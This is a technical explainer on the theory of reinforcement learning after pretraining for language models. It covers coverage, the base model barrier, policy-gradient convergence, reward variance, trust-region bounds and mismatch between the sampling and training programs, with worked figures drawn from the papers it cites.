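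### Why pretraining produces coverage

Chen and colleagues studied why next-token prediction gives a model useful coverage. They proved that if a developer samples about $N$ responses and keeps the best, the shortfall from a good policy is of the same order as $\text{Cov}_N$. They treat the distribution of the training text as the good policy and assume that this text contains good responses reasonably often. If a tenth of the text's responses to a task are right, and the model fails to cover a share $\epsilon$ of the text at level $N/10$, the error is about $10\epsilon$.

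Developers usually judge pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model predicts text on average. A low loss does imply some coverage:

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{\log(N/e)}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the text distribution and the model over a whole response, so it usually grows with length. If it averages 0.01 per token, it comes to about 164 over 16,384 tokens, and the bound is vacuous until $N$ exceeds $10^{71}$.

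Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose one response appears in 1 of every 10,000 texts, and the model trains on 1,000 texts. There is a 90% chance that none of them contains the response. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it probability zero, which makes the divergence infinite, but the model fails to cover only 0.01% of the text. If it trains on 100,000 texts instead, it will almost certainly estimate the response's probability to within a factor of two. In both cases, the share of text that the model fails to cover is at most of order one over the number of training texts.

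The general proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. When the model gives a training text $1/N$ of its true probability, its loss on that text is $\log N$ higher than the true distribution's. If this happens on a share $c$ of the texts, the average loss rises by $c \log N$. The model with the lowest training loss must make up this difference by having a lower loss than the true distribution on the remaining texts. With enough data, its loss there can be only slightly lower, so $c$ must be small. The argument assumes that the class of models contains the true distribution, a form of realizability.

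For a model that is linear in $d$ fixed features, the uncovered share after $n$ training texts is of order $d/n$, with at most a logarithmic dependence on length, but the divergence can be at least $H/(4n)$ even with a single feature. In an experiment on graph problems by Chen and colleagues, the final divergence also grew in proportion to response length, while coverage did not get worse. Within a training run, coverage sometimes got worse while the divergence kept improving.

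These bounds describe the model that best fits the training data, which gradient descent may not reach. Chen and colleagues also proved that plain stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size can produce a model whose coverage worsens as sequences get longer, and that normalising the gradients removes this dependence on length.

The theory also implies that pretraining data should strongly affect later reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on competition problems. Pretraining a 4-billion-weight model on the original data raised the starting score but barely changed the gain.

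### The base model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* relates the cost of policy-gradient training to the probability that the base model gives to correct responses. Its proofs make three main assumptions:

- The network's features stay fixed, and training changes only the weights that combine them linearly into token scores.
- Each prompt has exactly one correct response.
- Some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token at least $\gamma$ above every other token, all the way along the correct response. The number $\gamma$ is the *margin*.

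Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$ on every prompt. A variant of policy gradient then lowers the failure rate to $\varepsilon$ after a number of scored responses of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving out logarithms. A sampled response that turns out to be correct is as useful as a solved example. The margin limits the number of mistakes from which the model has to learn to about $1/\gamma^2$, and finding a correct response after a mistake takes about $1/\alpha$ samples. The $1/\varepsilon$ term covers the prompts that the model must attempt before it has made enough mistakes.

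With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 11,000 scored responses if $\alpha$ is 1%, and about 1 million if $\alpha$ is 0.01%. The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, but only for margins $\gamma$ below $1/H$. For responses of 16,384 tokens, a margin that small makes $1/\gamma^2$ at least 268 million, which already exceeds the 1.64 million responses in Cheng and colleagues' run.

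#### The likelihood quantile

Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the paper replaces $\alpha$ with the *likelihood quantile* $Q(\varepsilon)$. If prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, $Q(\varepsilon)$ is the cutoff for the lowest $\varepsilon$ fraction. With one correct response per prompt, it contains the same information as the coverage profile, which gives the share of prompts below a chosen likelihood instead of the likelihood at a chosen share.

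Among the 100 prompts in the earlier example, $Q(0.05)$ is 1% and $Q(0.005)$ is one in a billion. Reducing failures to 5% therefore requires about 100 samples per mistake, while reducing them to 0.5% requires about a billion.

If the base model does no better than uniform guessing on a share of the prompts, any algorithm that receives only outcome rewards needs, in the worst case, on the order of $A^H$ scored responses to reduce the failure rate well below that share. This is the *base model barrier*. Better pretraining cannot remove it in general. Any pretraining method can leave a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts at the level of guessing if it has fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ solved examples, and with many more than that, the pretrained model already fails on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts.

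This means that reinforcement learning adds almost nothing to accuracy in the worst case, where the base model either already solves a prompt reliably or can't solve it at all. Real base models solve many problems occasionally, and the theorem predicts rapid progress on those problems. In experiments by Samineni and colleagues, GRPO raised a model's score on Countdown from 0.09% to 71%.

#### How process rewards help

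If a checker can tell after every token whether the response is still correct, the worst-case complexity falls from about $A^H/\gamma^2$ to about $HA/\gamma^2$, apart from the $1/\varepsilon$ term. With $H = 128$ tokens and a vocabulary of $A = 32$, $A^H$ is about $10^{193}$ and $HA$ is 4,096.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* compares outcome and process rewards in a simulation of that size, using a linear model and prompts clustered around 32 centres. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ at four of the centres. Training then ran for 4,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each. Outcome rewards never raised that probability at any of the four centres, while process rewards raised the average across them.

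But with a checker this accurate, a program could find the whole correct response by trying tokens at each position until one passed. A real process reward is less reliable, and when a problem has several valid solutions, it cannot compare each token with a single correct one.

### Changing the starting probability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tested the effect of coverage by training models to write one particular film quotation. In one condition, the reward was zero unless the whole quotation appeared. In the other, it depended on how few single-character edits would turn the response into the quotation. These are the probabilities of writing the quotation for unmodified models, measured from 10,000 samples:

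| Model | Before training | After exact-match reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Because the models differ in other ways, a comparison within one model is more informative. Fine-tuning Qwen2-1.5B on the quotation raised the quotation's starting probability from 0.31% to 7.96%, and reinforcement learning with the exact-match reward then raised it to 92.5%. When fine-tuning lowered the starting probability to 0.00%, reinforcement learning failed in all four models.

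In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved a competition problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate only to 10.2%, although Qwen2-7B had learned the quotation almost perfectly from a similar starting probability. So the initial success rate alone does not determine how much a model improves.

With partial credit for intermediate steps, the success rate rose to 92.2%. A judge model checked for five milestones chosen for this problem, and an answer of 118, a known near miss, also earned 0.6. Few developers could write such a detailed reward for every training problem. When fine-tuning had first suppressed the correct answer, training with partial credit raised the average reward to about 0.6, but the model never produced the correct answer. The paper concludes that dense rewards can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model.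 Its results back this claim for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour that never appeared in the initial samples.

#### Knowing the steps without combining them

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asked whether a model needs coverage of complete solutions or only of the separate skills they require. The task used two operations on a five-digit string. One rotates the string left by one place, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds.

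Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then trained each version with GRPO for 150 updates. Only a fully correct solution earned a reward. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on 150 held-out problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs after training.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
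| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The three models trained on both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from GRPO because they never produced a rewarded solution. The models trained on rotation and 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to perform the addition alone, but they sometimes performed it correctly within a full solution, and they improved with GRPO. In these tests, occasional success on the complete task predicted improvement better than skill at the separate steps.

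Gemma's rise from 0% to 47.6% looks like an exception. Qu found that before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, though it had solved none of the held-out ones. Successes on very few problems were therefore enough for the model to learn a method that worked on many others. This transfer between problems may also explain why starting rates of 0.1% to 0.5% were enough here, whereas similar rates led to little progress on the film quotation.

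#### A correct method that the model rarely uses

A model can also have good coverage that its most probable answer doesn't show. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers from scratch to find the parity, or product, of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. Short training examples gave only the answer, while long ones included the running product after every number. Neural networks learn the long method easily but need an impractical amount of data to learn the short one.

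After training on 12.8 million examples, a quarter of them long, the model still could not solve the task when it always chose the most probable token. It gave short answers and was right half the time. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it gave long answers about a quarter of the time and got those right, which raised its overall accuracy to about 62.5%.

In the simplest version of reinforcement learning for this task, the model trains only on its own correct responses. If a share $p$ of all responses are long, every long response is right and half the short ones are. The long share among correct responses is then

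$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Repeated rounds take this share from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%, because the ratio of long to short responses doubles each time.

The model uses the long method by default once $p$ exceeds one third. After the first token, a short response ends and a long one continues. Half of the short guesses begin with the same token as the long solution, so after that token, continuing is more probable than stopping only if $p > (1-p)/2$. Reaching this threshold takes one round when $p$ starts at 25% and six when it starts at 1%.

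Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the number of rounds grows with $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$ in a simplified linear model, and observed the one-third threshold in transformers. When 25% of the examples were long, reinforcement learning raised the transformers' accuracy to 100% almost immediately, though it could fail if it began too early in pretraining. The pretraining data already contained the right method, so these experiments show how reinforcement learning makes a rare method dominant, but don't test whether it can discover a new one.

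### Measuring coverage before training

Nobody can measure the coverage coefficient of a real model, because it is a maximum over every prompt and response and depends on a best policy that does not yet exist. Chen and colleagues point out that the coverage profile cannot generally be estimated either, since it depends on the unknown true probabilities of the training text. Distillation is an exception, because the target is another model whose probabilities developers can read.

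Comparing several checkpoints from the same pretraining run is easier. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament on held-out text. For each checkpoint and each rival, the developer counts the texts to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability as the checkpoint does. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. On the graph problems, the tournament selected checkpoints with better Pass@N than those with the lowest divergence. The tournament ranks the candidates but does not show whether the winner covers a new task well enough.

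Developers can measure Pass@N directly by sampling responses. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from throughout pretraining and found that higher Pass@N beforehand generally went with higher Pass@N afterwards. Some of this is expected because a stronger checkpoint starts ahead. Pass@N also cannot predict the result of an individual run. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining from about 2% to 18% on school maths problems, but runs from some early checkpoints failed with certain random seeds.

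Pass@N can overstate coverage when answers are easy to guess, as in the parity task, where half of all guesses are right. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful responses.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* estimated the likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B and its base model from 64 responses to each of 500 maths problems. On the hardest problems, the estimate was zero for both models. But a model that solves a problem 4.6% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and training can make use of a success rate that high. The sampling settings also excluded the least probable tokens, so the estimate could miss solutions that training at temperature 1 would find.

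Gemma's result shows how a test can record no successes even when a model can occasionally succeed. If Gemma succeeded once on each of the six training problems it solved, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts in the held-out test had a 64% chance of producing no successes.

Ruling out a success rate of $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ attempts, so detecting rare successes takes about as many attempts as finding them during training. Taking 64 samples for each of the 48,000 problems in the run of Cheng and colleagues would require 3.1 million responses, nearly twice as many as the run itself used. Testing a few hundred of the problems requires far fewer responses, but it only estimates the share of all the problems that the model can already solve, without identifying which of the untested ones it can solve.

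## What is proved about policy gradients

Coverage limits any algorithm that learns by sampling from the base model. Other theorems are about whether the policy gradient's repeated small updates reach a good policy, and how many updates that takes.

### A separate parameter for every choice

The cleanest results concern a *tabular softmax* policy, which has its own parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for every pair of state and action:

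$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}$$

A language model turns token scores into probabilities with the same formula, but it computes all the scores from one shared set of weights.

The expected return is not a concave function of the parameters, so gradient ascent could in principle stop at a policy that is only locally best. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) proved that a tabular softmax policy nevertheless converges to an optimal one if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and episodes can start in any state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved how fast it converges. After $t$ updates, the expected return is below the optimum by an amount of order $1/t$, with a constant that includes $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the lowest probability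 that the policy gives to a best action at any time during training.

That constant can be enormous. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs MDPs with three actions in which the number of updates needed to converge grows faster than exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted counterpart of the horizon. This happens even with exact gradients and evenly spread starting states. Convergence is slow because some actions look bad until the policy has improved in the states they lead to, and by then the policy has almost stopped choosing them.

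The starting distribution matters because a state that the policy never reaches contributes nothing to the gradient. A language model's episodes all start from prompts, so the condition of Agarwal and colleagues fails unless the developer also restarts from unfinished responses. Treating each response as a single action meets the condition, since the prompts are then the only states. But $c$ is then at most the base model's probability of the best response, so if that probability is one in a million, $1/c^2$ is at least a trillion.

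According to Suk and Duan's *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), another reason these guarantees are hard to extend to language models is that a pass-or-fail score provides very little gradient information.

### The plateau at low success rates

A policy with only two outcomes, right and wrong, shows where the time goes. Let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability of success, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. With very small steps, $\theta$ therefore changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, and $p$ changes at that rate times $p(1-p)$ again:

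$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2$$

The first factor of $p(1-p)$ is the size of the gradient, and the second is how much a change in $\theta$ moves $p$. Both are tiny when success is rare. For small $p$ the equation is close to $dp/dt = p^2$, so leaving the plateau takes a time of order $1/p$. Exactly, the time from a starting rate $p_0$ to one half is

$$\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

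The curve is symmetric, so going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%. This slow approach to 100% matches the $1/t$ convergence rate that Mei and colleagues proved.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the gradient to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the time to one half falls to about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$.

| Starting success rate | Time to 50%, plain gradient | Time to 50%, GRPO weighting | Groups of 16 with mixed scores |
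|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 81% |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 | 0.16% |

The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so comparisons within a column mean more than comparisons across columns.

The GRPO times assume exact gradients, and estimating the gradient from a finite group of responses removes most of the speed-up. If the success probability $p$ is much lower than one in sixteen, nearly every group of 16 that produces an update contains exactly one right response. The average update is then about $3.9p$, so it is again proportional to $p$. The time to raise $p$ from 0.01% to 50% is roughly 2,600 instead of 200.

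The equation also leaves out any help that a prompt gets from training on others.

### Rewards that barely differ

Averaged over a policy's own responses, the direction $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. The policy gradient is therefore a covariance:

$$\nabla J = \text{Cov}\big(R,\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big)$$

For a given prompt, the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$, so it is zero if every response gets the same reward, however high or low. GRPO computes a sample version of this covariance, which is why a group with equal rewards produces no update. If the rewards differ only slightly, the gradient is small, because its length is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla \log \pi$.

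Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a bound on training time. For any softmax language model, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\text{average variance of the reward under the initial policy}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The proof also has to rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly. Razin and colleagues did this by showing that the higher derivatives are also small when the variance is low, so the policy cannot soon start changing faster.

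Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three equally likely responses should score 0, 0.5 and 1, and a reward model gives them 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The model ranks every pair correctly, but the policy gradient it produces is 500 times too small.

Policy gradient training can raise the true reward faster with a very inaccurate reward model than with a perfectly accurate one. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to all others. Among 1,000 possible responses, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, because only pairs that include the high-scoring response get different scores. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a tabular policy, training with such a model can raise the true reward in a time of order $1/p$,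 where $p$ is the initial probability of a good response, while training with a perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long.

The same reward model can also work well for training one language model and poorly for another. If it distinguishes only between responses that a policy rarely generates, the responses that the policy usually generates get almost equal scores.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo the uniform shrinking in the three-response example, but it would not help when a reward model's large gaps are in the wrong places. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held for models of up to 8 billion weights, including under sample-based methods such as GRPO. Training on a reward model with a higher variance sometimes gave better results than training directly on the true reward.

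### Noise and information in a single score

With an outcome reward, one score multiplies the gradient terms of every token. Write $S_t$ for $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, expands the variance of the estimate:

$$\text{Var}\Big(R\sum_t S_t\Big) = \sum_t \text{Var}(R S_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \text{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j)$$

A response of 16,384 tokens has about 134 million pairs, so Jang concludes that the variance could grow with the square of the length.

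That is too pessimistic when the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the current policy wrote the response. Multiplying by such a reward cannot lengthen the sum $\sum_t S_t$. Given the tokens before it, each $S_t$ averages zero, so the cross terms in the expected squared length of that sum vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|R\sum_t S_t\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|S_t\|^2$$

The noise is therefore at most proportional to the length. If the expected gradient stays the same, a response four times as long might need four times as many samples for an equally precise gradient estimate. Suk and Duan likewise get a linear dependence on length where a cruder analysis gives a quadratic one.

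Scoring intermediate steps would reduce the noise. A token cannot affect earlier rewards, so its gradient term needs to include only later ones. According to Jang, developers still score whole responses because reliable scores for single tokens are hard to define.

A pass-or-fail score also carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

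bits per response. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.0015 at 0.01%. The 1.64 million responses in the mathematics run of Cheng and colleagues could therefore supply at most 1.64 million bits, or about 205 kilobytes, to a model with 14 billion weights.

This limits how much the model can learn from the scores about which answers are right, but not how much its behaviour can change. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, a model could already carry out the long method, and training only had to make it do so.

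### The trust-region guarantee

Developers use a batch of responses from one policy to choose another. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the batch, $\pi$ the updated policy and $\rho_t$ the ratio of their probabilities for token $t$. Training in effect predicts the gain in expected reward with a surrogate,

$$L = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big(R \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big)$$

which counts the effect of changing each token while $\mu$ writes the rest. The prediction is accurate for very small changes. For larger ones it fails, because changes to early tokens lead $\pi$ to unfinished responses that $\mu$ would seldom have written.

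The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the next-token distributions of $\mu$ and $\pi$, and assume the reward lies between 0 and 1.

- In any state, switching from $\mu$'s token probabilities to $\pi$'s changes the expected reward by at most $2\varepsilon$.
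- After $t-1$ tokens, the two policies' distributions over unfinished responses are at most $(t-1)\varepsilon$ apart.
- The error from position $t$ is at most twice the product of these, or $4(t-1)\varepsilon^2$.

Summing over $T$ tokens gives

$$|J(\pi) - J(\mu) - L| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, $\varepsilon^2 \le \delta/2$. If $L$ exceeds the right-hand side, the new policy is certainly better than the old one. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove this form for text generation, since the original version contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and becomes infinite without discounting.

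With 4,096 tokens and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the bound is 1,677, although the reward can never change by more than 1. At Cheng and colleagues' 16,384-token limit, the bound is about 26,800.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derived smaller bounds. KL divergences add up over tokens, and total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so $\sqrt{(t-1)\delta/2}$ can replace the distance $(t-1)\varepsilon$. This lowers the power of $T$ from 2 to 3/2. Two further bounds use the divergence over the whole response, written $D_{\text{KL}}$ or $D_{\text{TV}}$.

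| Bound | Value for $T = 4{,}096$, $\delta = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|
| $T(T-1)\,\delta$ | 1,677 |
| $\tfrac{4}{3}T^{3/2}\,\delta$ | 35.0 |
| $2T\sqrt{\delta\, D_{\text{KL}}}$ with $D_{\text{KL}} = 0.01$ | 8.2 |
| $4T\varepsilon\, D_{\text{TV}}$ with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, $D_{\text{TV}} = 0.05$ | 4.1 |

The last two values depend on an extra assumption. A whole-response divergence of 0.01 averages $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ per token, about 1/40 of the permitted maximum.

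Even 4.1 exceeds the whole range of the reward, and a bound just below 1 would still be of little use. The success rate in Cheng and colleagues' 200-step run could rise by at most 1 in total, or 0.005 per step on average. For the $T^{3/2}$ bound to certify a gain that small at 4,096 tokens, $\delta$ must be below about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$.

Li, Liu and colleagues also propose discarding every response that contains a token whose divergence exceeds $\delta$. The guarantee requires a divergence below $\delta$ in every reachable state, including those the batch missed, so discarding responses does not by itself produce it. They acknowledge that if the condition holds, there is nothing to discard. The rule is useful for detecting violations and removing unreliable gradients, and it kept Qwen3-8B-Base stable during training with a maximum allowed divergence of 0.05. At 4,096 tokens, that threshold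 gives an error bound of about 2,600, which is too large for the theorem to explain the stability.

A vacuous bound can still help researchers design a better algorithm. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error from a change at position $t$ is weighted by $T-t$, the number of tokens still to come. Its method therefore sets stricter limits for early tokens and also caps the average divergence of every prefix. A cap at a tenth of the single-token limit makes the bound ten times smaller, though it still grows with $T^2$. In the paper's tests, the method had the best average scores on recent AIME competitions across several model sizes.

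### Two programs running the same weights

The policy that generates the responses differs from the policy being trained even before the first update. Most systems sample responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding error, and sometimes use different precision. As a result, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

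The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports occasional very large disagreements in such a model, while those in an ordinary dense model stayed close to zero. Many systems keep sampling with old weights after the trainer has updated them, which adds a second source of mismatch.

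*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether the numerical differences matter.

The study compared vLLM, a widely used sampling program, with VeXact, a sampler built for the study whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and plain REINFORCE, the vLLM run improved at first but collapsed after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753. A dense model with 1.7 billion weights, trained with GRPO, also collapsed with vLLM and stayed stable with VeXact. Only the sampler differed within each pair of runs, which is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin training, at least in runs of several hundred steps or more.

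Measured divergences do not bring the trust-region bound below 1. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) reports an average log-probability gap of about 0.02 per token when the sampler used 8-bit numbers, and below 0.001 when it used 16-bit ones. If every token in a 4,096-token response diverged by that average, the $T^{3/2}$ argument, with each distance capped at 1, would give a bound of about 1,600 for the 8-bit sampler and up to about 310 for the 16-bit one. A bound below 1 requires a divergence under $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ at every token.

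The average KL divergence in 16-bit might be as small as the $10^{-4}$ assumed above, but the bound depends on the maximum. In the GRPO runs with vLLM, the largest log-probability gap in a batch came close to 1. For a token with a probability of one half, a gap of 1 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.25, which is 2,500 times larger than assumed.

#### Correcting the mismatch

In principle, a trainer can correct for the sampler by weighting each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, but a few tokens get very large weights. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues trained, exact weighting made their bound on the gradient's squared error more than twenty times as large as it was without correction. They instead cap the weights, with a tighter cap where the model is more confident. This method gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three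 models they tested.

Capping the weights does not always help. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training collapsed sooner with capped weights than with uncapped ones. Results from Li, Zhou and Lan suggest that the right correction depends on the source of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch.

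| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with the initial weights throughout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Centring subtracts the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under the sampler at each point in the text. That average is zero when the trainer's own policy generates the text, but not when another policy does. Centring works well against rounding errors, which stay about the same size throughout training. Errors from old sampler weights are harder to correct because a biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased.

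PPO's clipping does not reliably prevent a large change in the policy. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the usual limits, even though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. Qi and colleagues traced the instability in one test to updates of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. With no limit on how far the policy could move, training collapsed even at a very low learning rate. It became stable when they blocked only the updates on wrong responses that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of all updates.

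### The gradient gap and the size of a step

Suk and Duan wrote their theorems for pass-or-fail rewards. Let $g^+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the right responses to a prompt, and $g^-$ the average over the wrong ones. They call the difference the *gradient gap*, and it is proportional to the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = J(1-J)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

where $J$ is the success rate. The factor $J(1-J)$ is the source of the plateau, and the gap itself need not shrink when success is rare.

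Suppose each update moves the weights a distance $\eta$ in some direction, and let $\Delta$ be the component of the gradient gap along that direction. Suk and Duan prove that the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{J}{1-J}$, rise by at least

$$\Delta\,\eta - (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2$$

$G$ is the greatest possible length of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, and $L$ limits how fast that vector changes as the weights move. A step size of at most $\Delta / (2(L+8G^2))$ therefore always improves the policy. If $\Delta$ stays above some positive value, the failure rate falls exponentially to zero with a fixed step size.

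This also shortens the plateau. Each step adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, so going from 0.01% to 50% takes only twice as many steps as going from 1% to 50%, instead of nearly a hundred times as many. But the trainer needs the direction of the gap, and it cannot estimate $g^+$ without a right response, which still takes about $1/p$ samples to find.

A step in the right direction can still lower the success rate if it is too large. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which any step size between about $60\Delta/(L+G^2)$ and some upper limit lowers the success rate until it reaches zero. This can happen when the wrong responses vary much more than the right ones, so that a large step makes some of the wrong ones far more probable. They call the threshold sharp, which is true of how it scales, but in their construction the smallest step that provably fails is at least 540 times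 the largest that provably works.

For responses of many tokens, the safe step size is inversely proportional to the typical length. GRPO divides by length, which gives the right scaling and may be why this division stabilises training. Dividing by a constant typical length would also satisfy the theorem. It does not require dividing by each response's own length, which makes GRPO penalise long wrong answers less per token.

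As the success rate $J$ approaches 1, the safe step also shrinks in proportion to $1-J$, while GRPO's step shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. At $J = 0.99$, these factors are 0.01 and about 0.1. Suk and Duan suggest that the resulting overshooting could explain why training often stalls below 100% success.

The analysis covers one prompt at a time. With many prompts, an update that suits some may be useless or too large for others. Suk and Duan checked their predictions only on a simulated bandit with 100 arms, using exact gradients and no language model. In that simulation, the success rate followed the predicted curve, and some contexts improved quickly while others did not. Nobody can yet calculate a safe learning rate for a real model this way, because $G$ and $L$ are maxima over all responses and all weights.

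### When an outcome reward teaches the right steps

A rising success rate does not show that the model is learning the correct method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies this for problems that take a fixed number of steps. At each step, the model picks one skill from a fixed set, and that skill determines the next token. Training changes only the probability of picking each skill at each position. For every prompt, the system resamples until the final answer is correct, and it trains only on the correct responses.

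Whether training makes a skill more likely at a given step depends on the *task-advantage ratio*:

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{\Pr(\text{final answer passes} \mid \text{another skill chosen})}$$

The expected update is proportional to $1 - 1/\rho$, so training favours a skill exactly when choosing it makes success more likely. Suppose the correct skill at every step keeps a ratio of at least $1+\alpha$, and every wrong skill stays below 1. For a chain of $n$ steps, training then reaches a failure rate of $\epsilon$ after a number of updates of order

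$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)\, \frac{n^2 \log(n/m)}{m^2}$$

where $m$ is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and the lowest initial probability of a correct skill.

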